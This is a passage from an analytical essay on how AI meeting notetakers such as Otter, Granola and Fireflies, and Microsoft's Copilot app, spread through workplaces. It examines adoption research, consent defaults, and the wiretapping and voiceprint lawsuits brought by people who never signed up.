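Most people at work meet the same colleagues repeatedly, which is a serious problem for the invented example. For R to reach 3.12, Maria's notetaker has to reach six new people every week for 26 weeks, or 156 in all. If it reaches the same six every week instead, and each weekly email has a fresh 2% chance of turning a colleague into a spreading user, Maria recruits about 2.5 people over that time. If anyone who ignores the first email also ignores the rest, she recruits only 0.12, and keeping the account connected after the first week adds nothing. The effect of obstruction therefore depends on whether an old account keeps reaching new people or repeated emails eventually persuade those who ignored the first.

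*Dangerous connections* (2016), which models disease among people with a fixed number of partners, gives the general limit. If each person has n partners, then R = β(n − 1)/(β + γ), where β is the rate of transmission to each partner and γ is the rate of recovery. The formula uses n − 1 because one of the partners passed on the infection. However slow the recovery, R can't exceed n − 1. Likewise, if Maria recruits a colleague who meets only six people, including her, that colleague can recruit at most five others. Some of those five probably meet Maria too and have already had her summaries.

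The final-size equation leaves this overlap out. It assumes that each contact reaches a random member of the population and that everyone is equally likely to adopt. In a company of close teams, a notetaker might spread through one whole team and never reach the next, so 31% and 95% are better read as illustrations than as forecasts. But large meetings can carry it between teams. The Ontario hospital's notetaker emailed 65 people after one meeting. At the invented rate of 2%, an email to that many people would produce 1.3 new spreading users.

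Repeated contact from different colleagues can also make people more likely to adopt. In a *simple contagion*, each contact has an independent chance of success. In a *complex contagion*, an idea associated with the sociologist Damon Centola, people need encouragement from several others, as they might before joining a protest or switching to an unfamiliar tool. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (2025) tested this in a nationwide marketing experiment. The researchers randomly assigned people to have either one or two friends who were prompted to share a coupon for mobile data. Encouragement from two friends had more effect than two independent chances would have, which strongly supported complex contagion.

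If notetakers spread this way, close-knit teams could help them spread. A worker might ignore Maria's summary but sign up after three colleagues' notetakers have each sent one, because by then using a notetaker looks normal for the team. A single early user would find it harder to start the spread, but the spread would be harder to stop once several people in a team had signed up. Aral and Walker's trial doesn't show whether this happens, because they stopped counting a friend as soon as that friend knew more than one person using the app.

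AI agents may adopt things more readily than people do. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) ran two choice experiments on five language models and compared the results with those of people who had recently taken part in the same experiments. Compared with people, the models chose to adopt after fewer of their contacts had. When Feng and colleagues put these lower thresholds into simulated networks, even a modest share of AI agents increased total adoption. The simulations do not show how workplace agents behave, but they suggest that if a company lets agents choose their own tools, those tools could spread further than they would through staff alone.

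### Do colleagues spread AI tools at work?

The best recent evidence comes from *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, in which Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. They tracked when engineers first opened Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run by typing commands. Each week, they counted how many of an engineer's colleagues had used it in the previous 14 days. They then compared the engineer's odds of trying it with those of an engineer with no colleagues who had recently used it, accounting for the week, division and previous use of AI tools.

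| Colleagues who had recently used Copilot CLI | Odds of trying it | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of those under the same manager's manager | 216% higher | 66% higher |
| The engineer's direct manager | 82% higher | 22% higher |

Engineers had 54% higher odds of trying the tool when at least a quarter of the people they regularly exchanged code reviews with had used it, and their odds of continuing were similarly higher. These increases in odds somewhat overstate the change in probability. If an engineer with no such colleagues who had used the tool had a 5% chance of trying it in a given week, odds 216% higher would raise that chance to about 14%.

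Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell how much of this was influence, because similar engineers may work near each other and adopt the same tools for their own reasons. The strongest link was also with a broad part of the organization rather than with the colleagues who review an engineer's code. That could reflect a push from a senior manager as easily as persuasion among peers, since the study accounted only for differences between large divisions. All three researchers work for Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes Copilot CLI. They recommend making colleagues' use of such tools more visible.

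A randomized study would separate these explanations, but a large one that gave some workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot was not well suited to the task. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that even in the teams with the most licenses, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had access on average. The researchers said they might therefore be unable to detect team effects. They were also measuring changes in how people worked, not whether one person's use led another to adopt Copilot.

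The Microsoft figures still make it plausible that workers copy each other's AI tools without any recruiting emails. They may have good reason to. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that engineers who adopted the coding agents completed about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have, which supports Shim's claim that employees bring in tools they want. But use by an engineer's manager, or by the wider group under the same manager's manager, was much more strongly linked to trying Copilot CLI than to continuing to use it. A notetaker with auto-join can keep spreading even after its user loses interest.

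## Otter: automatic joining and the consent of people who never signed up

A faculty member at Carleton College in Minnesota learned that Otter had recorded a Google Meet call when the transcript arrived by email. Reportedly, nobody on the call had meant to switch it on. In *An Uninvited Guest*, Vosburg (2026) suspects that the cause was a forgotten account still connected to its owner's calendar.

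Vosburg, a technologist at the college, could not reproduce the incident. In the tests, Otter's notetaker announced itself, appeared in the list of participants and could join only if the host admitted it. Vosburg did manage to record calls without notifying the other participants, by using Otter's browser extension or the record button on its website. Even then, Vosburg had to choose to record, either on the spot or through an automatic setting.

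If Vosburg is right about the cause, someone made a choice in the Carleton case too, but made it alone and perhaps long before the call. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Vosburg doesn't identify the account holder. A California lawsuit is now testing whether one person's choice counts as consent for everyone else in the meeting.

### Whom Otter asks

Justin Brewer of San Jacinto, California, never had an Otter account. On February 24, 2025, he took part in a Zoom meeting in which someone else used Otter's notetaker, and on August 15 he sued Otter in federal court. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose conversations Otter has captured in the same way since August 2023, except account holders and hosts who authorized the notetaker.

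Brewer's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) uses Otter's help pages to describe whom the notetaker asks for permission to join and record a meeting. If the host has no Otter account, the notetaker asks the host. If the host has linked an Otter account to Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams, it may join without asking anybody. It never asks the other participants. Otter can notify them before the meeting, but this notice is off unless the account holder turns it on.

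Otter doesn't ask a linked host for permission in two situations, which the lawyers don't separate. If the notetaker belongs to the host, the host has already agreed to let it join automatically, and asking again before every meeting would be a nuisance. If it belongs to a guest, the host has agreed to use Otter but not to let this guest record. In both situations, the other participants haven't agreed to anything.

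Otter leaves it to its users to ask other people for permission. In its privacy policy, it told account holders to "please make sure" they had permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties" before sharing those people's information. Maria could accept that policy at sign-up and never think of it again, and she can hardly ask the people in a meeting she skips. *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, advises companies that depend on other people's consent to obtain it themselves, or to build the product so that nobody can use it without getting that consent.

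Brewer claims less about his own meeting than the news coverage suggested. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he alleged Otter was "secretly recording" a confidential conversation. In the complaint, he says he had no reason to suspect that Otter, rather than the account holder, would obtain and keep what he said. He doesn't say whether he saw the notetaker in the participant list. His case therefore depends heavily on Otter's use of the conversation to train its software, not only on the recording.

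Otter said in its policy that it trained its AI on "de-identified" audio, meaning recordings with identifying information removed, and on transcripts that might contain personal information. It promised to get explicit permission before people reviewed particular recordings, for example through a box that a user ticks when rating a transcript. But according to Brewer, the notetaker gave people in the meeting no link to the policy and no notice of how Otter would use their data.

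### Turning it off

The host can stop the notetaker during a meeting, and so can the account holder, according to the instructions in SCRMC's *Removing Otter AI Notetaker In a Live Meeting*. Brewer's lawyers overstate slightly when they say that only the host can. An ordinary participant has to ask the host or the account holder, whereas Read AI lets anyone in the meeting stop the recording. Brewer's lawyers cite this contrast as evidence of Otter's intent. Vosburg warns that an ejected notetaker will try again at the next meeting it finds on the same calendar.

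The account holder can stop auto-join for longer. SCRMC's help-desk article *Turning Off Otter AI notetaker* (October 2025) tells users to choose "Meetings I manually select" in the settings. This ends auto-join except for meetings the user had switched on individually, so the user also has to check upcoming events one by one. An older guide from the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, gives separate instructions for turning off auto-join and turning off the automatic sharing of conversations. The Sisters of Mercy help desk says the notetaker may keep joining Teams meetings after a user disconnects the calendar in Otter, if Otter still has permission in the user's Google, Microsoft or Apple account.

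All of this assumes the account holder remembers having an account. A host has to rely on the meeting's entry settings. At Carleton, restricting a Google Meet call to trusted participants and turning on the waiting room seemed to keep Otter out unless the host approved it. Zoom's newer rule on authorizing meeting bots would not have helped, because the call was on Google Meet.

### One person's consent or everyone's

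Federal law and most states allow a conversation to be recorded if one participant consents. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* gives Texas, New York and Washington, DC, as examples. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. Federal law doesn't displace stricter state rules, so someone in Texas may need everyone's consent to record a call with a colleague in California.

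Under a one-party rule, Maria's agreement covers a meeting she attends. Her position is weaker when she skips a meeting, because the rule requires the consent of a participant and she isn't one. Someone present would have to consent, such as a host who admitted the notetaker. If the notetaker joined without asking the host, it is hard to say who consented.

Minnesota is a one-party consent state, so a conversation can legally be recorded if one participant agrees. Vosburg mentions this but still thinks an unannounced transcript is a breach of trust, since people expect advising sessions and departmental discussions to stay confidential. Vosburg says Otter's defaults "prioritize convenience over consent."

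*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that, under an exception in federal law, one person's consent does not protect a recording made for the purpose of committing a separate crime or tort (a civil wrong that people can sue over). Brewer argues that Otter commits such wrongs when it takes people's words to train its software for profit. If a court agrees, the account holder's consent would no longer protect Otter under federal law, even for calls in one-party states.

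### A tape recorder or an eavesdropper

Section 631 of California's Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping provision, forbids anyone to learn the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all the parties. The parties themselves are exempt, so Otter's liability under this section depends on whether it counts as the account holder's tool or as a separate listener.

Two old cases show the difference between a participant recording a call and an outsider listening in. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), Ulrich taped a phone conversation with Rogers and later played it to other people. The court held that this was not eavesdropping, because Rogers knew that Ulrich was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked Clark to listen in secretly while she spoke to her ex-husband. California's highest court let the ex-husband's claim proceed even though she had requested the eavesdropping.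 Otter says it resembles Ulrich's tape recorder, while Brewer says it resembles Clark.

Another judge in the same federal district had considered a similar question four days before Brewer sued. Eliza Taylor had phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, and given an automated voice her name, address and credit card details. She thought she was dealing only with Domino's, but a company called ConverseNow was running the voice. Its website advertised that its "self-learning system" improved by processing millions of conversations a month.

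In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California compares two tests that courts have used (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

Under the *extension* test, a vendor counts as part of its client as long as it handles the data only for that client. In the leading example, *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a company called FullStory recorded the keystrokes and clicks of visitors to Noom's website, stored them and let Noom analyze them. The plaintiffs did not allege that FullStory used the data itself, so the court treated FullStory like a tape recorder.

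Under the capability test, a vendor is a third party if it could use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does. The court in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) based this on the wording of section 631, which forbids intercepting a communication in one clause and using what someone has intercepted in another. If interception required using the contents, the clause about use would add nothing. The court also pointed out that Clark's intended use of the information made no difference in *Ribas*.

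The judge in *Taylor* adopted the capability test and let the case proceed. ConverseNow's statements about improving its products were enough to suggest that it could use the calls for its own purposes. Taylor also alleged that ConverseNow was already doing so, which distinguished her case from *Graham*.

The choice of test matters most for a company that could train on meetings but doesn't. Read AI, for example, says it trains only if the customer ticks a box. Under the extension test, it would look like a tape recorder when a customer leaves the box empty. Under the capability test, a court could ask whether anything in the contract or the software prevents Read AI from reusing the data. The capability test therefore gives companies a reason to give up the right to reuse data, which protects people better than a promise not to use that right.

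Plaintiffs still need to support their claims with facts under the capability test. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, the court had adopted the test but at first found too little to suggest that Salesforce could do anything with customers' chats except supply them to its client. The plaintiff then added details of how Salesforce used the chats to train AI models, and the court accepted that Salesforce was a third party.

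Both tests depend on what the company does or could do with the data, so neither is a good measure of whether non-users agreed to anything. A notetaker whose maker had no way to reuse recordings might pass both tests while joining the same meetings and asking the same few people for permission. Non-users in California would then have to rely on section 632, which requires everyone's consent before anyone, including a participant, records a confidential conversation. Under that section, Maria, who clicked through a set-up screen, might be at risk of a lawsuit instead of the company that designed the screen.

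### What Judge Lee decided

The court combined four class actions against Otter, including Brewer's, into *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. Otter asked Judge Eumi K. Lee to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury and so had no standing to sue. At the hearing on August 3, 2026, Lee said she was "not persuaded" (Miller, *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*, 2026). Ten days later she ruled that recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations without consent was a plausible injury (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026).

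O’Connell, in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, gives the fullest account of what happened to each claim.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs say Otter did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal wiretapping | Intercepted conversations for a wrongful purpose | Goes forward |
| California wiretapping | Listened in as a third party without everyone's consent | Goes forward for every California plaintiff |
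| Illinois biometric privacy | Collected voiceprints, which can identify people by their voices | Goes forward |
| Federal and California computer access | Used participants' computers without authorization | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs showed no loss that these laws recognize |
| Invasion of privacy | Intruded on private conversations | Goes forward only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider |

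The plaintiffs may amend most of the dismissed claims. Large sums are at stake because California allows $5,000 per violation and Brewer's lawyers believe the class includes thousands of people.

The allegation that Otter trained AI models on customers' meetings helped the plaintiffs under both California and federal law. Otter had argued that it only provided a service at the direction of the account holder or host. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Lee found it plausible that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models. That allowed the plaintiffs to argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper under California law. Because they allege actual use, they have a good argument under the extension test as well as the capability test. The alleged training also supports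 their federal claim, and O’Connell reports that Lee found their theory that Otter had a wrongful purpose plausible too. Without this allegation, Otter could more easily have relied on the account holder's consent under federal law and on the comparison with a tape recorder under California law.

Lee ruled on the pleadings, a stage at which a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Lee has not found that Otter eavesdropped on anyone, though some lawyers' summaries obscure this. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), for example, describes the court as holding that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. The plaintiffs now have a chance to prove their allegations, and Otter can bring evidence about how it handles recordings and what people in the meetings knew.

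According to Clifford Chance, plaintiffs who merely called their conversations "private" or "sensitive" had not said enough to support their confidentiality claims, because they needed to describe the substance of what they discussed. This is a reasonable check on vague claims, but it awkwardly requires people to reveal part of a private conversation to sue over its exposure. It also suggests that these claims will be harder for someone recorded in a routine staff meeting than for a patient talking to a doctor.

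*Thele v. Google* shows why it matters that Brewer had no Otter account, and so no settings to change. In that case, users of Gmail, Chat and Meet complained that Google had turned on AI features by default. A court in the same district dismissed their complaint in July 2026. According to Bleicher and Landis, the users had not identified any personal information that the AI accessed, and they could not seek an order against the features because they could turn the features off. The users have since amended their complaint.

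### Otter's side

Otter denies the allegations, and it helps Otter's defense that its notetaker normally joins as a visible participant. *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes the case against Granola as worse on notice because Granola's software records without joining the call. Vosburg's tests support Otter on this point. A host who sees the notetaker and lets it in has chosen to allow it, and participants who see it and keep talking have at least been warned.

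It is also reasonable to expect account holders to do some of the asking, since they know their colleagues, know whether a meeting is sensitive, and can ask in one sentence at the start. Otter's software joins meetings on other companies' platforms and can't put a question on every participant's screen, but the company that runs the platform can. In April 2026, Google announced that administrators could require participants on supported devices to agree before Google Meet starts its own notes, recordings or transcripts (*Require explicit consent for take notes with Gemini recordings and transcripts*, 2026). Like Otter, Google offered a better way to ask but left it off by default.

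A recent ruling may also help Otter argue that training is a normal part of its service. In *Lisota v. Heartland*, a case about an AI tool that analyzed phone calls for a dental company, the court dismissed a federal wiretapping claim under an exception for the ordinary course of business. The court considered refining the AI with call data "at minimum incidental" to providing the service, Inside Class Actions reports. That reasoning would not settle the California claims, but it conflicts with the idea that training turns a service provider into an eavesdropper. Holland & Knight (2026) found in May that early rulings on AI and privacy were split.

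De-identification is harder to assess. If Otter removes everything that could identify a speaker before training, the harm to Brewer is smaller than his complaint implies. His lawyers object that Otter has never explained its method. They also cite *De-identification is not enough* (2024), in which researchers attacked a model trained on de-identified clinical notes and could often tell whether a particular note had been in the training data. The study is a reason for doubt, but it did not test Otter or meeting audio. Otter also promised to de-identify only the audio, and acknowledged that the transcripts it trained on might contain personal information.

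The advance notice is the weakest part of Otter's defense. If the company relies on account holders to get permission, it could help them by sending the notice by default. Otter has already built the feature, and changing the default would not require Zoom's or Google's cooperation. A notice would also have given the people at Carleton a chance to object before the call. Some would probably have declined, and Otter would lose recordings and perhaps customers through such refusals. Brewer's lawyers credit the notetaker with much of Otter's growth to more than 25 million users, but they don't say how many of those users first encountered it in someone else's meeting.

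### How often people get asked

A July 2026 survey gives a rough idea of what happens when asking for permission is left to whoever brings the notetaker. The law firm Kolmogorov Law commissioned the survey and wrote the article that KEYT published as *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings*. The polling platform Pollfish questioned 500 employed US adults, and 167 (33.4%) said an AI notetaker had been present in their work meetings. Pollfish asked those 167 people about permission.

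| Did anyone ask permission first? | Share of the 167 |
|---|---|
| Always | 34.7% |
| Sometimes | 36.5% |
| Never; the notetaker simply appeared | 25.1% |
| No; they learned of the recording afterward | 3.6% |

The firm emphasizes that 65.3% of these workers were asked for consent inconsistently or never, but 71.2% were asked at least sometimes. A law firm has an interest in making the legal risk look large, and the article dwells on how many workers would call a lawyer or join a class action if a company repeatedly recorded them without consent. The sample is also small. With the stated margin of error of 7.6 percentage points, the share who were always asked could be anywhere from about 27% to 42%, and that margin doesn't account for any difference between Pollfish's respondents and other workers.

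The figures cover all AI notetakers, including Zoom's and Microsoft's, so they don't measure Otter's conduct. They also depend on people noticing the software and remembering what happened. Another 22.4% of the full sample couldn't say whether a notetaker had ever recorded them.

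## Granola and Fireflies: recording without a visible bot, and voiceprints

Granola is an AI notetaker that runs on one person's computer and never appears in the call. Some of the workers who couldn't say whether a notetaker had ever recorded them may have been talking to a colleague who used it. Fireflies, like Otter, sends a visible bot. Non-users have sued both companies.

### How one computer can record a whole call

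During a video call, each participant's computer receives and plays the other participants' voices. According to Granola's help pages, its desktop app captures that sound along with the user's microphone and sends both to a transcription company in real time. Nothing extra joins the call, so the host sees no bot in the participant list to admit or remove. Waiting rooms and Zoom's rule on authorizing meeting bots don't stop this recording because they control only entry to the call.

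The same method works for any call that plays through the computer, and the microphone can pick up a conversation across a table. The app can't separate one program's sound from another's, so background music may end up in the transcript.

PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models* reports that the lawsuit describes Granola as automatically joining scheduled calls. But according to Granola's help pages, transcription starts only if the user clicks a meeting notification or opens a note, although a note opened early will start transcribing at the scheduled time. Granola on Maria's laptop could not record a meeting that she skipped. It probably would not have caused the Ontario hospital's breach either, because the physician was absent and the product doesn't automatically email notes to everyone on the invitation.

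Stopping is less reliable. Granola tries to detect the end of a call and also stops after 15 minutes without new audio. But if the user goes straight into another call, the meeting app may keep the microphone active, and Granola may combine both conversations into one transcript. The people in the later call may then be transcribed because of a click made for the earlier one.

### What the user gains and everyone else loses

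In *Why Granola doesn't use a bot*, Granola's founders, Pedregal and Stephenson, compare a meeting bot to a "creepy third party lurking in the corner of every call" and say that bots behave differently on each platform and can't attend in-person meetings. Other people dislike the bots too, but they can eject one only if they can see it. Corporate lawyers have begun ejecting notetaking bots before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), which cites The New York Times.

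The founders acknowledge this trade-off. Chris Pedregal, the chief executive, told Platformer's Casey Newton in *This AI notetaker won't sell surveillance to your boss* that "other people don't know you're using it" unless the user tells them. He said the aim was a tool that always worked, not a hidden one, and blamed the meeting platforms for offering no way to ask everyone in a call for consent. He has a point, because the consent prompt that Google announced in April 2026 covers Google's own notes and recordings, not Granola's.

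Granola has also advertised its invisibility. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) quotes a line from Granola's website that the lawsuit relies on: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." According to PPC Land, the lawsuit also cites Granola's argument that visible bots change how people behave in client calls and interviews. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to tell people about the transcript. A job candidate who would answer differently knowing about it is giving answers they might not have agreed to put on record.

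Pedregal expects transcription to become the norm in work meetings, so that anyone who objects will have to say so. People can object to a visible bot when they see it, but Granola has no visible bot, so a careful person would have to bring up transcription in every meeting, including those where nobody is using Granola.

### Notices that someone has to turn on

Granola offers three ways to tell other people about the transcription.

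| Notice | What others see | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | A message that Granola is transcribing, with a link to a list of the people using it | It appears only after transcription starts |
| Watermark | A small badge on the user's video | It doesn't help when the user's camera is off |
| Calendar page | A warning before the call, with a button to join | The user has to install a separate add-on |

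The chat message and watermark are off unless someone enables them. Granola says administrators on the Enterprise plan can turn them on for everyone. Other users have to do it themselves, which the founders say takes a couple of minutes. Each time users start taking notes, Granola also reminds them to ask for permission, but the others in the call don't see the reminder.

With the calendar page, Granola comes closest to asking people first. The page replaces the usual meeting link, and attendees reach the call only after clicking "Join meeting", according to Google Workspace Marketplace's *Granola for Google Calendar*. This weakens Pedregal's complaint about the platforms, because the page works through the calendar and needs no new feature from Zoom. But attendees can refuse only by staying out of the meeting, which an employee may not be free to do. The add-on also requests permission to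 see and edit events on all the user's calendars, and to run when the user is away. To ask attendees first, a user therefore has to give the software more control over the calendar than it needs to transcribe the call.

Granola can't simply switch on the chat message for everyone, because the message requires a browser extension in Google Meet and an extra permission on Apple computers. But the company could make these steps part of setup, so that a user who wanted to record without notifying others would have to decline them.

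### How Granola spreads without a bot

*Granola Runs Locally on Mac*, a note by the investment research firm Sacra, says that products like Otter grew fast because every meeting exposed new people to the bot. Granola has no visible bot, so it gives up that advertising and relies partly on shared notes to reach new people.

After a meeting, the user can send anyone a link to the notes. The recipient can read the summary and ask an AI chatbot about the meeting. Product Hunt's *Granola 2.0*, the launch announcement for a later version, says that this works "even without a Granola account". By default, Read AI makes people log in before they can see a report. Granola's *Sharing notes* says that the company doesn't automatically share notes with attendees and that receiving a note doesn't add anyone to the sender's workspace. People can join a workspace through an invitation link or a setting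 that admits those with the same company email domain.

These links are more like the invitations in Aral and Walker's Facebook trial than the notifications, because a person decides who gets each one. The recipient can judge the product before signing up, so a new account is better evidence that someone wanted it. Granola launched publicly in May 2024, and by March 2026 investors valued it at about $1.5 billion. That valuation doesn't show how many people use Granola, and the company doesn't say how many sign-ups come from shared notes, but it evidently attracted customers without a bot.

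The people quoted in the notes have less control over the links. If the user chooses the public setting, anyone who gets the link can ask the chatbot about what those people said. Viewers can't read the full transcript, but they can hover over a point in the summary to see more context from the transcript. According to PPC Land, the lawsuit also alleges that a summary posted to Slack, a workplace messaging service, stays visible there after the user makes the original note private.

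Granola's notices would also advertise the product. The chat message names Granola and includes a link, and the watermark displays its badge throughout the call. Turning them on by default could bring back some of the exposure the company lost by avoiding bots, so it's less likely that Granola leaves them off to get more sign-ups. A more likely reason is that some customers prefer not to announce that they're using the software.

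### Chamberlain v. Granola

Tarra Chamberlain, a Florida resident, never used Granola. She says it captured what she said on Teams or Zoom because someone else in the meeting was using it. On July 30, 2026, she sued in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, which her lawyers believe includes millions of people. Saladrigas and colleagues call suing on behalf of people who never used the product a novel theory, but Brewer had sued Otter on much the same basis a year earlier.

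Much of what Chamberlain alleges about the default settings also appears on Granola's help pages. On the Free and Business plans, the company may use anonymized data to improve its own models unless the user opts out, and on the Business plan each user has to do this separately. Enterprise customers are excluded by default. Granola forbids its outside AI suppliers to train on any customer's data. It can't guarantee that it didn't use someone's data before they opted out, and the lawsuit cites Granola's privacy policy as saying that removing data from a model would mean rebuilding the model.

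As Bleicher and Landis point out, people without accounts can't opt out. If Maria uses Granola's Free plan to take notes on a client call, the client's words may help improve Granola's models. If her employer pays for the Enterprise plan, they won't unless the employer changes the setting. The client has no say either way, and probably doesn't know which plan Maria has.

Granola's data policy is more protective in other respects. The company deletes the audio once it has a transcript, and notes are private even from the user's employer. Pedregal told Newton that chief executives regularly ask for access to every employee's transcripts and that he refuses. But the other people in the call have no control over the record of their own words. Granola keeps transcripts indefinitely unless the user or an administrator sets a limit, so a searchable record of the conversation remains after the audio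 is deleted.

Because the Granola user is in the meeting and can consent, Chamberlain's federal wiretapping claim, like Brewer's, depends on the exception for recordings made for a separate wrongful purpose. On August 12, Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) doubted that this argument would succeed, because the wrongs she alleges are essentially the recording itself. Judge Lee's Otter ruling, issued the next day, doesn't bind the judge in Chamberlain's case, but it makes Granola's training default more important to her claim.

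If the federal claim fails, she will have to rely on state law. Barnes & Thornburg expect that would make a nationwide class much harder to get, especially because she is from Florida and is relying on California statutes. When Bleicher and Landis reviewed the case on October 22, they reported no ruling on whether any of her claims could proceed.

### Fireflies and the measurement of a voice

Katelin Cruz attended an online meeting of Western Illinois Dreamers on November 18, 2025. Another participant turned on Fireflies through the organization's account. Cruz had no Fireflies account and had never accepted its terms. A month later she sued in federal court in Illinois, alleging in her *Class Action Complaint* that Fireflies had collected her voiceprint without permission.

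A voiceprint is a set of measurements that can distinguish one person's voice from another's. An ordinary recording stores the sound of a voice without these measurements. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* lists pitch, tone, cadence and speech patterns among the characteristics software may analyze. To put names in a transcript, a notetaker could measure these characteristics in each stretch of speech and group the stretches that match. If it kept the measurements, it could also recognize the same person in a later meeting. Banks and other organizations sometimes use voices to confirm customers' identities, so Cruz's lawyers argue that stolen voiceprints could expose people to fraud.

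Cruz's lawyers say that Fireflies' "Speaker Recognition" feature "necessarily" involves creating such a template. They overstate this, because a notetaker can label speakers without measuring their voices. Granola, for example, can take display names from Zoom, Teams or Google Meet. But Fireflies also advertises the feature for audio files, which usually have no participant list, so it probably relies on voices at least some of the time. Cruz will need evidence of how it worked in her meeting. Granola could face the same question about its phone app, which distinguishes speakers at in-person meetings.

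The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, treats a voiceprint as a biometric identifier. The sections that Cruz relies on require a company to do four things before collecting one:

1. Publish a policy on how long it keeps biometric data and when it destroys the data. The limit is three years after the person's last interaction with the company, or sooner if the original purpose has ended.
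2. Tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data.
3. Tell the person in writing why, and for how long.
4. Get a written release from the person.

The act allows people to sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that they don't have to show any further injury, according to Steptoe's *Listen Up*. Failing to ask for consent can therefore be enough for a claim, whereas the people suing Otter had to persuade a judge that recording itself had harmed them.

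Companies have argued that they hold only recordings, not voiceprints. In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois user sued over audio features on Facebook and Messenger, and Meta replied that it had never used her recordings to identify her. The judge refused to end the case on that basis, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Fireflies would have a harder time using this defense, because it advertises that it identifies speakers.

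Fireflies also can't easily argue that Cruz agreed. *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in September 2026 because the plaintiff had authorized the use of his voice data. But Cruz's proposed class excludes anyone who accepted Fireflies' terms before it collected their data. A person in a meeting with a notetaker supplies a voice sample just by talking. By contrast, users of Amazon's Voice ID deliberately teach the Alexa assistant to recognize them by reading phrases aloud in an app, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025) explains. Amazon still faces an Illinois class action over whether its notice and consent were adequate.

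Fireflies faces at least two related suits. Cruz's lawyers filed *Fricker v. Fireflies*, another Illinois biometric case, according to Top Class Actions (2026), and *Parrinello v. Fireflies* is in federal court in California. As of August 12, no court had ruled on the merits of any case against the company. *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) describes a September suit that applies the same legal theory to Zoom's built-in assistant.

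Cruz doesn't say whether she noticed Fireflies in her meeting. Her lawyers accept that the software can announce its presence, but say it doesn't tell people that it collects voiceprints. If they are right, someone who saw the bot and kept talking might have accepted a transcript, but could not have agreed to a voiceprint that nobody had mentioned. A visible bot does at least let people object to it. A lawyer who ejects Fireflies at the start of a call also prevents any voiceprint, even without knowing that the software might make one. The lawyer couldn't do this on a call with a Granola user who has left the notices off, because no bot would be visible.

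## Microsoft Copilot: an assistant installed by default

Microsoft could bring its AI assistant, Copilot, into an office without the help of a worker like Maria. Many employers already pay for Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and their computers regularly download updates for it. In September 2025 Microsoft announced that it would use these updates to install another program, the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, on Windows computers. The app combines Copilot's search, chat and agents.

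A supplier whose software an organization already uses can spread a new product without users recruiting each other. The reproduction number is zero because one person's copy of the app never leads to another's. In the Bass model, installation is purely outside influence, since a computer's chance of getting the app doesn't depend on how many colleagues have it. The invented notetaker could stop spreading early or reach only part of Maria's company, but Microsoft can reach nearly every eligible computer within weeks, whether or not anyone likes the product.

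Installing the app is also less intrusive than sending a notetaker to a meeting, because it puts an icon in the Start menu that people can ignore. The people who can claim a say in the installation are therefore the administrator, who is responsible for the organization's software, and the worker whose computer it is.

### A rollout that stopped and started again

Microsoft (2025) told administrators about the installation in notice MC1152323. Microsoft's message center shows only the current version of each notice, but a separate archive has all six versions of this one. These five versions contain the main changes.

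| Version | What Microsoft told administrators |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Installation will start in early October and finish by mid-November |
| November 19, 2025 | It will start in early December instead and finish by mid-December |
| March 16, 2026 | Microsoft has temporarily disabled it; copies already installed will stay |
| June 2, 2026 | It will resume in June |
| June 15, 2026 | It will run from mid-June to mid-July |

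Windows Central's *Microsoft won't force this Copilot app onto your PC's Start menu* reported in March that Microsoft had not explained the pause. It also mentioned that the company had dropped plans to put Copilot in Windows 11's notifications and settings, as part of an effort to reduce unwanted AI features. In its answers to administrators' questions, Microsoft attributes the pause to "a technical issue" without saying what the issue was. The installation resumed three months later on essentially the same terms, so the pause looks more like the result of a technical fault than part of that effort.

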